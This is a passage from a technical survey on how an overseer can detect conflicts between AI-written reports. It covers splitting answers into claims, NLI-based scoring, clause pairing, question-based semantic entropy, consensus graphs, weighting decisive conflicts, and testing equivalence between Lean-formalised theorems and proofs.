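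For each claim or sentence in an answer, they measured how well ten other whole answers from the same model supported it, and used this to predict whether it was false. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the best AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 for claims and from 0.57 to 0.72 for sentences. These results favour claims, but the two tasks are not equally hard, because a sentence can be partly true.

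Two other experiments varied claim size directly, and both found that the best size depends on the circumstances. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, repeatedly merged pairs of single-fact claims until each held up to 16 facts. They defined

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

so a single fact scores 0 and four facts score 2. With retrieved evidence, one fact-checking model was most confident at 0 and another at 2. (Confidence usually rose and fell with accuracy, but not always.)

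Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, varied the length of the text as well. They took passages of one to nine sentences, had GPT-4o split each into a fixed number of claims, and checked whether the passage was correct. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence passages, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Hu and colleagues explain this with a formula, written here in simpler notation:

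gain = a(1 − E) − A(1 − e)

Splitting a long answer into claims helps only if it raises the checker's accuracy by more than it adds in error. Suppose that searching for evidence once for the whole text has an error of 0.05, while splitting the text and searching for every piece have a combined error of 0.15. Splitting then adds 0.10 of error. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 0.70 on the whole text to 0.90 on the pieces gains 0.10 overall. A strong checker whose accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.95 loses about 0.05.

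So splitting short texts may stop being worthwhile as models improve. *MiniCheck* (2024) had already found that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4, at two to four times the cost. Liu and colleagues report that two recent Qwen models checked short claims best without splitting. These results are all from fact-checking, but an overseer would also split two reports to find where they differ.

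Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that splitting a text into small claims clearly improved fact-checking only when each claim came with its own evidence. Repeating the evidence for the whole text beside every claim did not help and often made the results worse.

One way to reduce the trade-off is to split only where necessary. *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) first runs an NLI model on whole sentences. It splits a sentence only if the model labels it neutral but still leans towards entailment or contradiction, and it skips neutral sentences that lean neither way. This took about 60% less time than splitting every sentence. However, skipping sentences is risky for conflict detection because a general NLI model can mistake a contradiction in a technical subject for a neutral pair, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge.

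*TriQua* instead records each condition separately but keeps it attached to its claim. From a sentence about France in 2026, it extracts the core statement that the population is 64.5 million and records the year and the exclusion of overseas departments as *qualifiers*. A checker can then mark the year wrong without rejecting the population figure. On 157 biographies, the resulting scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.092 when one wrong qualifier made the whole claim count as wrong.

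That is a modest gain, but the format suits comparison. For the dam, the core would be "the spillway passes 400 cubic metres a second" and the qualifier would be "gates: open". A detector could then report a conflict only when the qualifiers match, as He and Liu's language Lara does, but without needing a person to enter the qualifiers.

### What a list of claims leaves out

Even an accurate list of claims can lose the argument that connected them. Hu and colleagues include missing causal, comparative and contrasting links among the errors that splitting introduces. Suppose both dam reports state that the reservoir rose to a record level in 2019, that an earthquake struck the same year, and that the east wall then cracked. Report A attributes the crack to the high water, and Report B attributes it to the earthquake. If an extractor keeps only the three events, the lists will match even though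 the reports disagree about the cause, and so perhaps about whether lowering the reservoir would help. The extractor has to record "the high water caused the crack" as a separate claim.

Splitting an answer into claims also removes its emphasis. In a list of claims about a building, the year of construction and a crack in the wall each get one line. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made fact-checking worse, mainly because some questions drew the model towards side issues. *When Rubrics Fail* partly addresses this with an extraction prompt that tells the model to mark whether each claim is relevant to the question. Luo and colleagues give more weight to the themes that take up most of an answer, but length is a poor guide to importance. Their method would give very little weight to a crack mentioned once in ten pages of the building's history.

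A plain list also doesn't show which claims the conclusion depends on. Report A's conclusion that the spillway can carry a flood like that of 1974 depends on the figure of 400 cubic metres a second, but would still hold if the year of construction were wrong. An extractor could list, beside each claim, the other claims the report uses to support it. These links are most of the content of a mathematical proof, and Luo and colleagues warn that their method may break the logical flow of mathematical reasoning.

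## Comparing two answers claim by claim

Once both reports are lists of claims, a detector can check each claim against the whole other report, pair it with one claim there, turn it into a question for both models, or merge the reports into one graph that branches where they differ. Finding the right passage is usually harder than recognising the conflict, which many models do fairly well once the two statements are side by side.

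### Checking claims against the whole report

*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model gives different advice to people who differ only in gender, race or age. Its method, FiSCo, splits two answers into claims and has an LLM compare each claim with the whole of the other answer, using the NLI labels entailment, contradiction and neutral. FiSCo checks the claims from both answers, because checking only one answer's claims would miss whatever the other adds.

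The labels then go into a similarity score:

S = (αC_E + βC_N + γC_C) / (C_E + C_N + C_C)

C_E, C_N and C_C are the numbers of claims labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction, counted over both answers. The weights α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. By default α is 1 and the other two are 0, so S is the share of claims that the other answer supports.

Here are the labels for the original four-sentence reports on the dam, assuming that both spillway figures describe the same conditions and that a dam can be safe despite a crack:

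| Claim | What the other report contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A: Contractors built the dam in 1958. | Only "the late 1950s" | Neutral |
| A: The spillway passes 400 cubic metres a second. | 250 | Contradiction |
| A: The dam is safe. | A crack in the east wall | Neutral |
| A: The town should keep the reservoir full until May. | Lower it in March | Contradiction |
| B: Workers finished the dam in the late 1950s. | 1958 | Entailment |
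| B: The spillway passes 250 cubic metres a second. | 400 | Contradiction |
| B: The east wall has cracked. | Nothing about the wall | Neutral |
| B: The town should lower the reservoir in March. | Keep it full until May | Contradiction |

That makes one entailment, three neutral labels and four contradictions, so S is 1/8, or 0.125. The four contradictions come from only two conflicts, one about the spillway and one about the reservoir, because each conflict is counted once from each side. Advice isn't strictly true or false, so the prompt also has to tell the LLM to label two recommendations a contradiction when nobody could follow both.

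An LLM that reads the whole of the other report may also detect a conflict that depends on several claims together, as in the 1974 flood example.

NLI models can read only a limited length of text, so Luo and colleagues split the other answer into overlapping chunks and keep the scores from the chunk that most strongly supports the claim. This works for their purpose of finding support anywhere in the answer, but it could miss conflicts. Suppose Report B mentions on page 3 that the original plans gave the spillway a capacity of 400 cubic metres a second, and on page 20 that engineers measured 250. If the strongest support for Report A's claim is on page 3, the method discards the scores from page 20, where the conflict is. A conflict detector should also keep the scores from the chunk that most strongly contradicts the claim.

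Xu and colleagues tested how well FiSCo measures similarity. On 600 pairs of answers they built with known differences, it agreed with the known result 91% of the time, compared with 83% for the best embedding methods. They also asked people to choose which of two real answers was closer to a third, using 383 sets of three. FiSCo matched the human choice 80% of the time, and the best embedding method 77%. The human choices are an unreliable standard, since the kappa between annotators was only 0.395. The scores also depend on the checker model. When Xu and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 70B with each of three other models, the new similarity scores had rank correlations of only 0.50 to 0.57 with the old ones, where 1 would mean the same order.

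FiSCo also tries to separate real differences between two groups of answers from ordinary sampling noise, which an overseer comparing two models would like to do too. With ten answers in each group, there are 100 pairs that cross the groups and 90 that stay within one. FiSCo compares the two average similarities with Welch's t-test:

t = (mean across groups − mean within groups) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

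Here v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the scores, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs. If answers from different groups are clearly less alike than answers from the same group, sampling alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The test should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, but FiSCo reported a difference in 33% to 37% of cases where both groups of answers came from the same description of a person. This is probably because the test treats the 190 pairs as independent, although they all come from the same 20 answers.

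### Silence is not contradiction

FiSCo's default score can't distinguish a report that contradicts Report A from one that discusses something else. Suppose Report C also dates the dam to the late 1950s, but otherwise covers the fish in the reservoir, the access road and the visitor centre. Comparing it with Report A gives one entailment, seven neutral labels and no contradictions, yet S is 0.125, the same as for Report B.

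If β is 1, only contradictions lower the score, so Report B scores 0.5 and Report C scores 1. Xu and colleagues suggest this setting for judging whether a rewritten text has kept its meaning, but they advise keeping β below 0.8 because their fairness test became unstable as β approached 1. They explain that most of the answers they compared did not openly contradict each other, so most of the information about bias came from the neutral labels. An overseer looking for conflicts, by contrast, can leave most of that information out.

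Giving neutral a middle value is a common compromise. Luo and colleagues tried two versions of it, with a score or weight of 0.5, and both predicted factual accuracy less well than their own method of skipping some neutral sentences and splitting the rest. Other scores discard the neutral probability:

p(entailment) / (p(entailment) + p(contradiction))

This score can be misleading when the other report doesn't mention the subject. If an NLI model gives 96% to neutral, 3% to contradiction and 1% to entailment, the score is 0.25, which looks like a probable contradiction. Luo and colleagues use the same formula, but they first skip neutral sentences whose entailment and contradiction probabilities are within 0.1 of each other, which would remove this one.

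A stricter labelling rule also helps. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, counts a "hard contradiction" only if the judge can locate two specific passages that cannot both be true. The passages must refer to the same thing and measure it the same way, and the response must still assert both, without having withdrawn one or offered it as an alternative. The rule is for responses that contradict themselves, but it works equally well for comparing two reports. If one report makes a claim and the other omits it, that is not a hard contradiction, because there is no second passage to locate. A figure that a report mentions only to reject does not count either.

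### Pairing the claims

Another method is to match each clause with the one clause in the other report that addresses the same point. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) uses three categories. Two clauses overlap if they concern the same fact and are compatible, even if one is more detailed. They conflict if they concern the same fact and are incompatible. A clause is unique if it has no counterpart in the other report. For the dam reports, this gives one overlap (the dates), two conflicts, and one unique clause in each report ("The dam is safe" and "The east wall has cracked"). This is easier to read than eight separate labels, and it distinguishes points that one report omits from points on which the reports disagree.

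Hossain and Karmaker built a benchmark of 22,558 pairs of texts. Each pair is either two peer reviews of the same paper or two news articles about the same event or political topic. LLMs proposed the labels and voted on them, and people who checked a sample agreed with 83% of its conflict labels. The average pair has about 8 overlaps, 2 conflicts and 39 clauses that are unique to one text. A detector that treated every unique clause as a disagreement would therefore report about 18 of them for each conflict.

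They then tested 14 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. For five of these, they also split the task into parts. A model first saw two clauses and judged whether they conflicted. In another test, it received the relevant clauses from both texts and had to pair them correctly. In the full task, it received only the two texts and had to extract every conflicting pair. The table gives F1 for four of the models:

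| Model | Recognising a given conflict | Pairing given clauses | Extracting conflicts from full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 55.8% | 59.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 75.1% | 46.5% | 18.5% |
| Phi-4-14B | 86.5% | 79.4% | 30.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 74.9% | 48.6% |

So a model that can recognise a conflict often can't extract it. The drop is partly due to the scoring, since guessing does fairly well on a yes-or-no question but very badly on extraction. The scoring also required an extracted passage to closely match the benchmark's wording, so a model could lose marks for quoting too much or too little of the right sentence. Quoting too much or too little was the most common type among 300 of Gemma's errors, at 23%. Still, Gemma had found the right pair but given it the wrong label in only 6% of the errors, and most of the others were missed passages or bad pairings.

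Embedding search is an unreliable way to pair conflicting claims. For each clause that conflicted with the other text, Hossain and Karmaker used a small embedding model to rank that text's sentences by similarity. The conflicting sentence came first only 37% of the time and was in the top five 80% of the time. For overlapping clauses, the figures were 63% and 92%. A detector that pairs each claim only with its nearest neighbour would therefore miss most conflicts at the pairing step. Keeping five candidates is safer but means judging five times as many pairs.

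Training helped more than prompting. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen-3-32B's score on conflicts from 32% to 44% but slightly lowered Gemma's. Qwen-3-8B scored at most 23% with any prompt. After training on the benchmark's own examples it scored 51%, higher than any larger model in the test, and a quarter of the examples were enough to reach 48%. Hossain and Karmaker did not test the large commercial models, which would probably do better.

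These scores may not predict how well a model would compare a pair of reports, for two reasons. The researchers removed pairs of texts in which they found no conflict, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model reports a conflict when two texts agree. They also define conflict more loosely than this report does. In one of their examples, one text says an administration "said the policy would reduce household costs", and the other says it "acknowledged that the policy could increase costs for some households". Both can be true, because a policy can lower costs for most households and raise them for a few.

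### When do two claims match?

Even without a conflict, it can be hard to decide whether two claims address the same point. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, measured how completely a model's answer covers the facts in a reference answer. They compared human and LLM verdicts on 80 pairs of facts from each of two datasets. Majority verdicts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87 on questions that ask for a list and 0.85 on questions written by experts, though the researchers did the human labelling themselves. The remaining disagreements are instructive:

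| Reference fact | Model's answer | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places Pittston in Luzerne County | Describes where Pittston is, but not the county | Match | No match |
| Credits Finneas O'Connell as producer of "Bad Guy" | Describes his general role in Billie Eilish's videos | Match | No match |
| Investment inflows and job creation | Loss of market access and economic uncertainty | Match | No match |
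| Some workers may be unable to claim compensation for dismissal because of their illegal status | The Labour Relations Act applies only to legal employment | No match | Match |
| The Apuí Mosaic, a conservation area | Apuí, a municipality | No match | Match, for some |

People were usually more lenient than the LLMs. Ardestani and colleagues suggest that this is because people drew on context, while the LLMs followed the instructions strictly. In the Apuí case, they think a long justification in the answer may have distracted the LLMs from the difference between the two places.

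None of these pairs is a conflict, but a matching error can make a detector report a false conflict or miss a real one. If one report gave the area of Apuí and another gave the area of the Apuí Mosaic, a detector that treated them as the same place would wrongly report that the figures conflict. Now suppose that one report states that workers without legal status can claim compensation for dismissal, and another states only that the Act doesn't cover them. The reports may well conflict, but a detector that requires a close match would never compare the two sentences and would list both as unique.

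It seems best to match loosely and then label strictly. Ardestani and colleagues' own method works somewhat like this. For each reference fact, an LLM checks whether any of the candidate facts that share words with it, alone or together, cover the fact. If none do, the LLM checks candidates chosen by embedding. With the same Gemini model, this method scored an F1 of 0.86 on list questions, compared with 0.52 for a single prompt that gave the model all the facts from both answers to match. With the single prompt, the model often matched a reference fact to itself. The gain on expert questions was smaller, from 0.42 to 0.53.

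### Turning claims into questions

Farquhar and colleagues avoided matching altogether in an experiment on biographies. They had GPT-4 write about 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. An LLM split the biographies into 150 claims, and the researchers found that 45 of these were false. To predict which ones, they followed these steps:

1. An LLM writes six questions to which the claim could be an answer.
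2. GPT-4 answers each question three more times, as briefly as possible.
3. The method calculates the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
4. It averages the entropy over the six questions.

Asking the model a question keeps its answers on one subject. If the model instead rewrites a sentence from the same starting point, one version may describe a person's family and the next that person's profession. These versions differ because the model could have covered the facts in another order, so the difference doesn't show whether it is sure of them.

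The method separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. It takes a lot of computation, though, because it needs 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for 150 claims. Farquhar and colleagues also found that poorly written questions were the main source of error, since some missed obvious aspects of the claim.

An overseer could ask two models the same questions, such as "How much water can the dam's spillway pass with its gates open?" The models are then unlikely to answer about different things, and a model whose report didn't mention the spillway will still give an answer. But the new answers may differ from what the models wrote in their reports. If the town is going to act on the reports, the overseer has to compare the texts first, and questions are most useful for claims that appear in only one report. In the dam example,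 the overseer would then ask two questions, one about safety and one about the east wall.

When more than half of the new answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", Farquhar and colleagues gave the claim the highest possible uncertainty. That rule makes sense for finding claims that a model may have made up. It would have to change for finding conflicts, because answering "unknown" when asked whether the wall has cracked does not contradict a report that it has.

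### Merging answers into a graph

*Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) combines several answers into a consensus graph, or ConGr. It first lines up the words of the answers with an algorithm that biologists use to align protein sequences. The stretches of text that occur in every answer in the same order become shared nodes. An LLM then compares the passages between shared nodes, where the answers differ, and groups those with the same meaning. Each group becomes a separate branch. Every answer is a path through the graph, and the weight of each link is the share of answers that follow it.

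Suppose one model writes five reports on the dam, and all of them contain "The spillway passes" and, later, "cubic metres a second". If three have 400 between these phrases and two have 250, the graph splits into branches with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. An overseer can see where the reports differ and how many give each figure. The method also saves computation, because the LLM reads only the passages that differ. On biographies, its results were comparable to those of a method that uses LLMs to analyse every claim, and it made about a fifth as many calls to the second model.

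The graph depends on shared wording, which is common in answers from one model because of how companies train chatbots. In the biographies Ghosh and colleagues used, each set of five answers from one model shared an average of seven stretches of text, each about eight words long. Even then, 28% of the shared nodes contained only very common words such as "the" and "of", and 6 of 100 sets of answers had no shared nodes. Reports from two different models would probably share less wording. If one report puts its recommendation first and the other puts it last, the algorithm can't line them up, because it requires the same order.

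A branch also shows only that the answers differ. The graph branches where one report mentions a crack and the others don't, just as it does where the reports give 400 and 250. Somebody still has to label each branch as a conflict, an omission or a difference in detail.

Other graphs don't rely on wording or order. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) connects each claim to every sampled answer that entails it, then scores a claim as more uncertain if it is on the periphery of the network, with few connections. But a connection can be missing because an answer denies the claim or because it never mentions the subject, and this graph treats both cases the same way, as FiSCo does by default.

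### What a comparison of the methods measured

Bouchard and colleagues compared several of these methods in February 2026. They used five models (two versions of Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick), 500 requests for biographies, and 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each request, a model wrote one answer to examine and ten others to compare it with. An LLM marked each claim true or false by checking it against Wikipedia.

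The table shows how well each method picked out the false claims. The costs are for an answer with 25 claims, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Method | AUROC of the best version, across ten tests | Comparisons | Extra texts to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each claim against ten whole answers | 0.67–0.79 | 250 | 11 |
| Link claims and answers in a graph | 0.66–0.80 | 750 | 31 |
| Turn each claim into a question | 0.56–0.65 | 125 | 176 |

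Checking claims against whole answers came first in three of the ten tests and was within 0.01 of the best score in the other seven. The graphs were about as accurate but took more computation. Using five comparison answers worked nearly as well as using ten.

The question method did badly because there is seldom a good question to ask about a small claim. Bouchard and colleagues point out that "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, so a model can answer differently each time without making a mistake. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the answer. The full sentence lists all her professions, which allows the better question "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" Farquhar and colleagues may have had more success because their claims were larger.

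Checking a claim against a whole answer avoids both this problem and the matching problem. The checker doesn't need to write a question or choose the right sentence, and it can combine support from several places. But Bouchard and colleagues didn't test this method against pairing claim with claim, which they had ruled out because it required too much computation. When they worked with whole sentences, pairing was the best method in five of the ten tests and checking against the full answer was best in three, with small differences between them. For two reports of 25 claims each, pairing takes at most 625 comparisons, compared with 50 for checking every claim against the other report, so the extra computation is hardly a reason to avoid it.

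More importantly, this study measured how well the method detects false claims, and nobody labelled whether any two answers conflicted. As in the tests of semantic entropy, missing a falsehood that every answer repeats counts as a failure, although there is no conflict to find. If only one answer mentions a false detail, flagging it counts as a success, even though the other answers don't contradict it.

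Bouchard and colleagues scored claims by the probability that the other answers supported them, and separately by the probability that the other answers did not contradict them. Scoring by support was better at finding errors in all ten tests. The likely explanation is that claims a model invents are often missing from its other answers rather than contradicted by them, so a claim's absence is evidence that it is false. A conflict detector has to ignore that evidence. The best method for finding errors could therefore be a poor one for finding conflicts, so the ranking in the table may not apply there.

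### One decisive conflict among many claims

Any average over claims can hide a conflict that matters. Suppose that two reports on a dam make 20 claims each and agree on everything except the capacity of the spillway, which is 400 cubic metres a second in one and 250 in the other. Two of the 40 labels are contradictions, so the reports score 0.95 on FiSCo's scale. Another two reports, also with 20 claims each, agree about the spillway but differ on the year the dam opened, the length of the access road and the name of the contractor. Six of their labels are contradictions, so they score 0.85. An overseer who read the lowest-scoring pairs first would read the second pair before the first, even though the disagreement about the spillway matters more.

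Scoring by the worst claim instead of the average would catch the conflict over the spillway, but it would flag a conflict over the contractor's name just as strongly. Bouchard and colleagues found that an answer's lowest-scoring claim predicted its overall accuracy less well than the average did, with correlations 0.10 to 0.17 lower. They add that the minimum may still be preferable in high-risk uses, where missing one unsupported claim could do serious harm. An overseer's position is closer to these high-risk uses, but the minimum still doesn't show which conflicts to read first.

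The obvious remedy is to give claims different weights. If w_i is the weight of claim i, and c_i is 1 when the other report contradicts it and 0 otherwise, a weighted conflict score is

D = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i

If each report's claim about the spillway has a weight of 10 and every other claim has a weight of 1, the total weight is 58. The reports that differ on the spillway now score 20/58, or 0.34, and those that differ on three minor points score 6/58, or 0.10. The more important disagreement correctly scores higher, but only because someone knew in advance that the spillway mattered.

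*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes measures that use the question to identify key information and count errors in it more heavily. In its example, one answer to a question about the planets wrongly says there are nine, and another mixes up the order of Earth and Venus. A score that counts all claims equally rates the two answers the same, although only the first gets the main point wrong. Weighting by the question works well if the question specifies what information matters, but "Is the dam safe?" doesn't mention the spillway, even though the answer may depend on it.

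*MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models each write a reference answer, then gives a claim more weight the more of those answers mention it. This is sensible for checking facts that any good answer should include, but it's a poor way to weigh conflicts, because a problem that only one model noticed would get the lowest weight.

A better weight would reflect how much the conclusion depends on the claim. One way to estimate this is to replace the disputed claim in one report with the other report's version and check whether the conclusion still follows. For example, suppose Report A gives the spillway's capacity as 400 cubic metres a second and concludes that it can carry a flood like the one in 1974, which peaked at 310. If the other report's figure is 250, the conclusion no longer follows, but if it is 380, the conclusion stands. The result depends on the size of the difference as well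 as the subject of the claim, so it makes more sense to weight each conflict than to fix a weight for each claim beforehand.

This test only works if a report gives reasons for its conclusions. If Report A just states that the dam is safe, there is no argument to rerun, and the model has to guess the reasons. Changing one claim at a time can also miss conflicts that matter only in combination. Suppose Report A argues that the dam would survive a flood because the spillway is large enough, and also because an emergency channel could carry the water by itself. Replacing just one of these claims doesn't change the conclusion, so if Report B disputes both, each conflict gets a weight of zero.

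## When two proofs differ and when they conflict

In a mathematical proof, every claim should follow from the assumptions or from earlier claims. Comparing two proofs therefore means asking separately whether they reach the same conclusion, whether each is valid, and whether they use the same argument.

Two valid proofs of the same theorem never conflict, however different they are, because a reader who accepts their assumptions can accept both. If one model proves a statement and another proves its negation from the same assumptions, at least one proof contains an error, unless the assumptions contradict each other. Proofs that start from different assumptions can reach opposite conclusions and both be valid. For example, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in flat geometry and to less in hyperbolic geometry, and both results can be proved because the two geometries have different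 axioms.

Two proofs can also reach the same theorem and conflict on the way. Suppose that two models prove that there are infinitely many primes:

> **Proof A.** Multiply the first few primes together and add 1. The result is always a new prime, so the primes never run out.

> **Proof B.** If you multiply the first few primes together and add 1, the result may not be prime, but it always has a prime factor that is not among those you multiplied, so there are infinitely many primes.

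Proof B is right about the disputed step, or *lemma*: 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is not prime because it equals 59 × 509. The theorem is still true despite the error in Proof A, so a detector that compares only the conclusions would find no disagreement. That may be good enough for an overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but not for one who plans to use Proof A's lemma elsewhere.

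Proof A would be valid if it had begun, "Assume that these are all the primes." No prime would then divide the result, so the result would itself be a prime missing from the list, which contradicts the assumption. In that version, "the result is prime" holds only under an assumption that the proof later refutes. An extractor that dropped the assumption would create a false conflict with Proof B, just as dropping "with the gates open" created one about the dam's spillway.

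Two proofs can be tested for conflict by looking for a statement that one asserts and the other denies under the same assumptions. This is more useful than the test for two reports on a dam, which conflict if no possible state of the world makes all their claims true. Proof A's lemma implies that 30,031 is prime, which is false in every possible state of the world, so under the dam test the lemma would conflict with every theorem about triangles. Looking for a statement that the proofs disagree on requires the detector to recognise when two statements are the same.

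### Testing whether two statements are the same

Mathematicians increasingly write theorems in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's *kernel*, a small trusted program, checks that every step of a proof is valid, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. AI models now translate theorems from prose into Lean, a task called *autoformalisation*, and two models may translate the same theorem differently.

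The two-way entailment test used for meaning clusters can't tell theorems apart if a theorem prover replaces the NLI model. The prover tries to derive statement Q from statement P, and then P from Q. Any two theorems pass, because the prover can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion directly. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean now has proofs of both, so a prover can "derive" each from the other.

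The existing tool BEq+ limits the prover to a fixed set of strategies, but it still accepted 94% to 96% of 50 unrelated pairs that Yu and colleagues built to expose this problem. Using a stronger prover made the test less accurate. Among 2,236 pairs that people had labelled as different, BEq+ wrongly accepted 2 with its usual strategies and 16 with help from GPT-5.6 Luna, which is still under 1%.

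Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, found a much higher rate on harder pairs. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove both directions for 104 pairs that people had originally called equivalent but that Li and colleagues judged different. Under two of the four prompts, its proofs passed Lean's check in both directions for 43 and 45 of the 104 pairs. The most common defect in such pairs was an extra claim in one of the statements, and if that claim is a theorem, a prover can supply the missing proof.

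Their remedy is to restrict how one statement may turn into the other. SemantEq allows four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic of a statement
- replacing an expression with another that Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, states to be equal or equivalent
- changing the variables, for example by filling in a particular value
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping one of two conclusions

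None of these steps proves anything new. A program reads each finished proof and rejects it if it uses any other kind of step, with a few recorded exceptions, or if it doesn't depend on the starting statement. This check lets the prover improve without changing what counts as equivalent. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs established equivalence for up to 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs and none of the 104 different ones. BEq+ accepted 245 of the equivalent pairs and 2 of the different ones.

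The labels are less certain than these figures make them seem. Li and colleagues changed 102 labels from "equivalent" to "different", and they reviewed 88 of those pairs because their own programs had failed to accept them. The relabeling makes their method look better. On the benchmark's test questions, a version of SemantEq that searches for proofs without a language model found 65.6% of the equivalent pairs under the new labels and 51.4% under the old ones, though it beat BEq+ under both. Some correction was needed, since Yu and colleagues also re-examined the benchmark and disputed 340 of its 1,127 "equivalent" labels.

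Yu and colleagues' stricter program, ACE, compares the assumptions of one statement with those of the other, and does the same for the conclusions. It returns "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "inconclusive", so it doesn't treat a failed search as evidence of a difference. ACE rejected all 50 unrelated pairs, but it also returned "inequivalent" for 32% of the pairs that the re-examination had confirmed as equivalent. For example, it would separate "a < b" from "a + 1 < b + 1" because a doesn't equal a + 1 and b doesn't equal b + 1. "Inequivalent" means that the statements have different structures, so an overseer shouldn't read it as a conflict.

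Statements that mean different things may still be compatible. In one of the disputed pairs, the claim in both statements is that 8 divides n² − 1 when n is odd, but one covers only the natural numbers and the other also covers negative integers. Both are true. A proof in only one direction helps to identify such cases because it shows which statement is at least as strong as the other. In SemantEq, between 49 and 70 of the 104 different pairs, depending on the prompt, passed in exactly one direction. To find a conflict, the prover would have to derive the negation of one statement from the other, under similar restrictions.

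### What the equivalence test misses

Both methods compare a translation with a *reference*, a formal statement that people already trust. If the reference contains a mistake, a translation with the same mistake passes, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. An overseer with two machine-written translations has no reference. If both models leave out the same condition, their statements will be equivalent and both will be wrong.

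Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, try to compare the translation with the original prose. A language model reads the theorem and writes *probes*, which are statements that should or should not follow from it. A model then translates the probes into Lean, and a prover checks which ones follow from the formal statement. Suppose the theorem is "for every number there is a larger prime", and the translation swaps the order to "there is a prime larger than every number". The probe "some prime is larger than itself" follows from the faulty version but not from the original.

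On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of prose and Lean statements, this method caught 89.6% of the translations with altered meanings, compared with 63.3% for an LLM judge, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. But Mohammad and Sheikh define a faithful translation as one that is provably equivalent to those a competent mathematician would accept, so any theorem would count as a faithful translation of any other, even an unrelated one. A perfect prover would also get the same results from every true statement, because it could prove each true probe without using the statement. The method therefore seems to depend partly on limiting the prover to 30 seconds per query. It also misses some changes of notation that don't affect what the prover can derive. The probes are also machine-translated, so a misreading that affects both the theorem and its probes could go unnoticed.

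### Five proofs that the primes never end

Two valid proofs of the same statement do not conflict, but an overseer may still want to know whether they use the same argument. If neither proof has been checked in Lean, two different arguments are better evidence for the theorem than one argument written twice.

Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, tested ways to measure this difference on five proofs that there are infinitely many primes:

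- **Euclid.** Suppose that a finite set contains every prime. Multiply its members together and add 1. The smallest prime factor of the result must be in the set, so it divides two consecutive whole numbers, which is impossible.
- **Euclid rearranged.** This version first proves, as a lemma, that every finite set of primes leaves one out, and then derives the theorem.
- **Euclid in smaller steps.** This spells out why a member of the set divides the product.
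- **Goldbach.** The numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, each of the form 2^(2^i) + 1, have no prime factors in common. Each needs a prime of its own, so no finite set of primes is enough.
- **Furstenberg.** This proof uses topology, the study of properties such as whether a set is "open". It defines the open sets of whole numbers so that every non-empty one is infinite. If there were finitely many primes, the set containing only 1 and −1 would be open, which is a contradiction.

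Nikolaou labelled the three Euclid proofs as the same, Goldbach's as similar to them and Furstenberg's as very dissimilar. These labels are his own judgement, and he suggests asking a panel of mathematicians to test them. He then wrote all five proofs in a small proof checker and compared them using 19 measures from six families. The table gives one measure from each family, where 1 means identical to Euclid's proof.

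| Family | What the example measures | Euclid rearranged | Goldbach | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Edits needed to turn one written proof into the other | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Structural | How the conclusion is connected to the lemmas | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Dependency and resource | Overlap in the results each proof relies on | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Semantic | Whether the proofs produce the same missing prime | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
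| Information-theoretic | How much the prose versions shrink when compressed together | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Higher-categorical | How much detail one must ignore before the proofs count as the same | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The raw syntactic scores can't distinguish a rewrite from a new argument. Moving part of Euclid's proof into a lemma takes about as many edits as replacing the whole proof with Furstenberg's topological one. Nikolaou also simplified each proof to a *normal form*, which puts lemmas back into the main proof and removes detours. The original and rearranged versions of Euclid's proof then became identical, but Furstenberg's proof was still closer to Euclid's than Goldbach's was (0.55 against 0.51).

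Measures based on dependencies matched his judgement best. The one in the table divides the number of results that both proofs rely on by the number that either relies on:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Euclid's proof relies on 13 results, including basic principles, and Goldbach's on 17. They share 9 of the 21 distinct results, so their similarity is 9/21, or 0.43.

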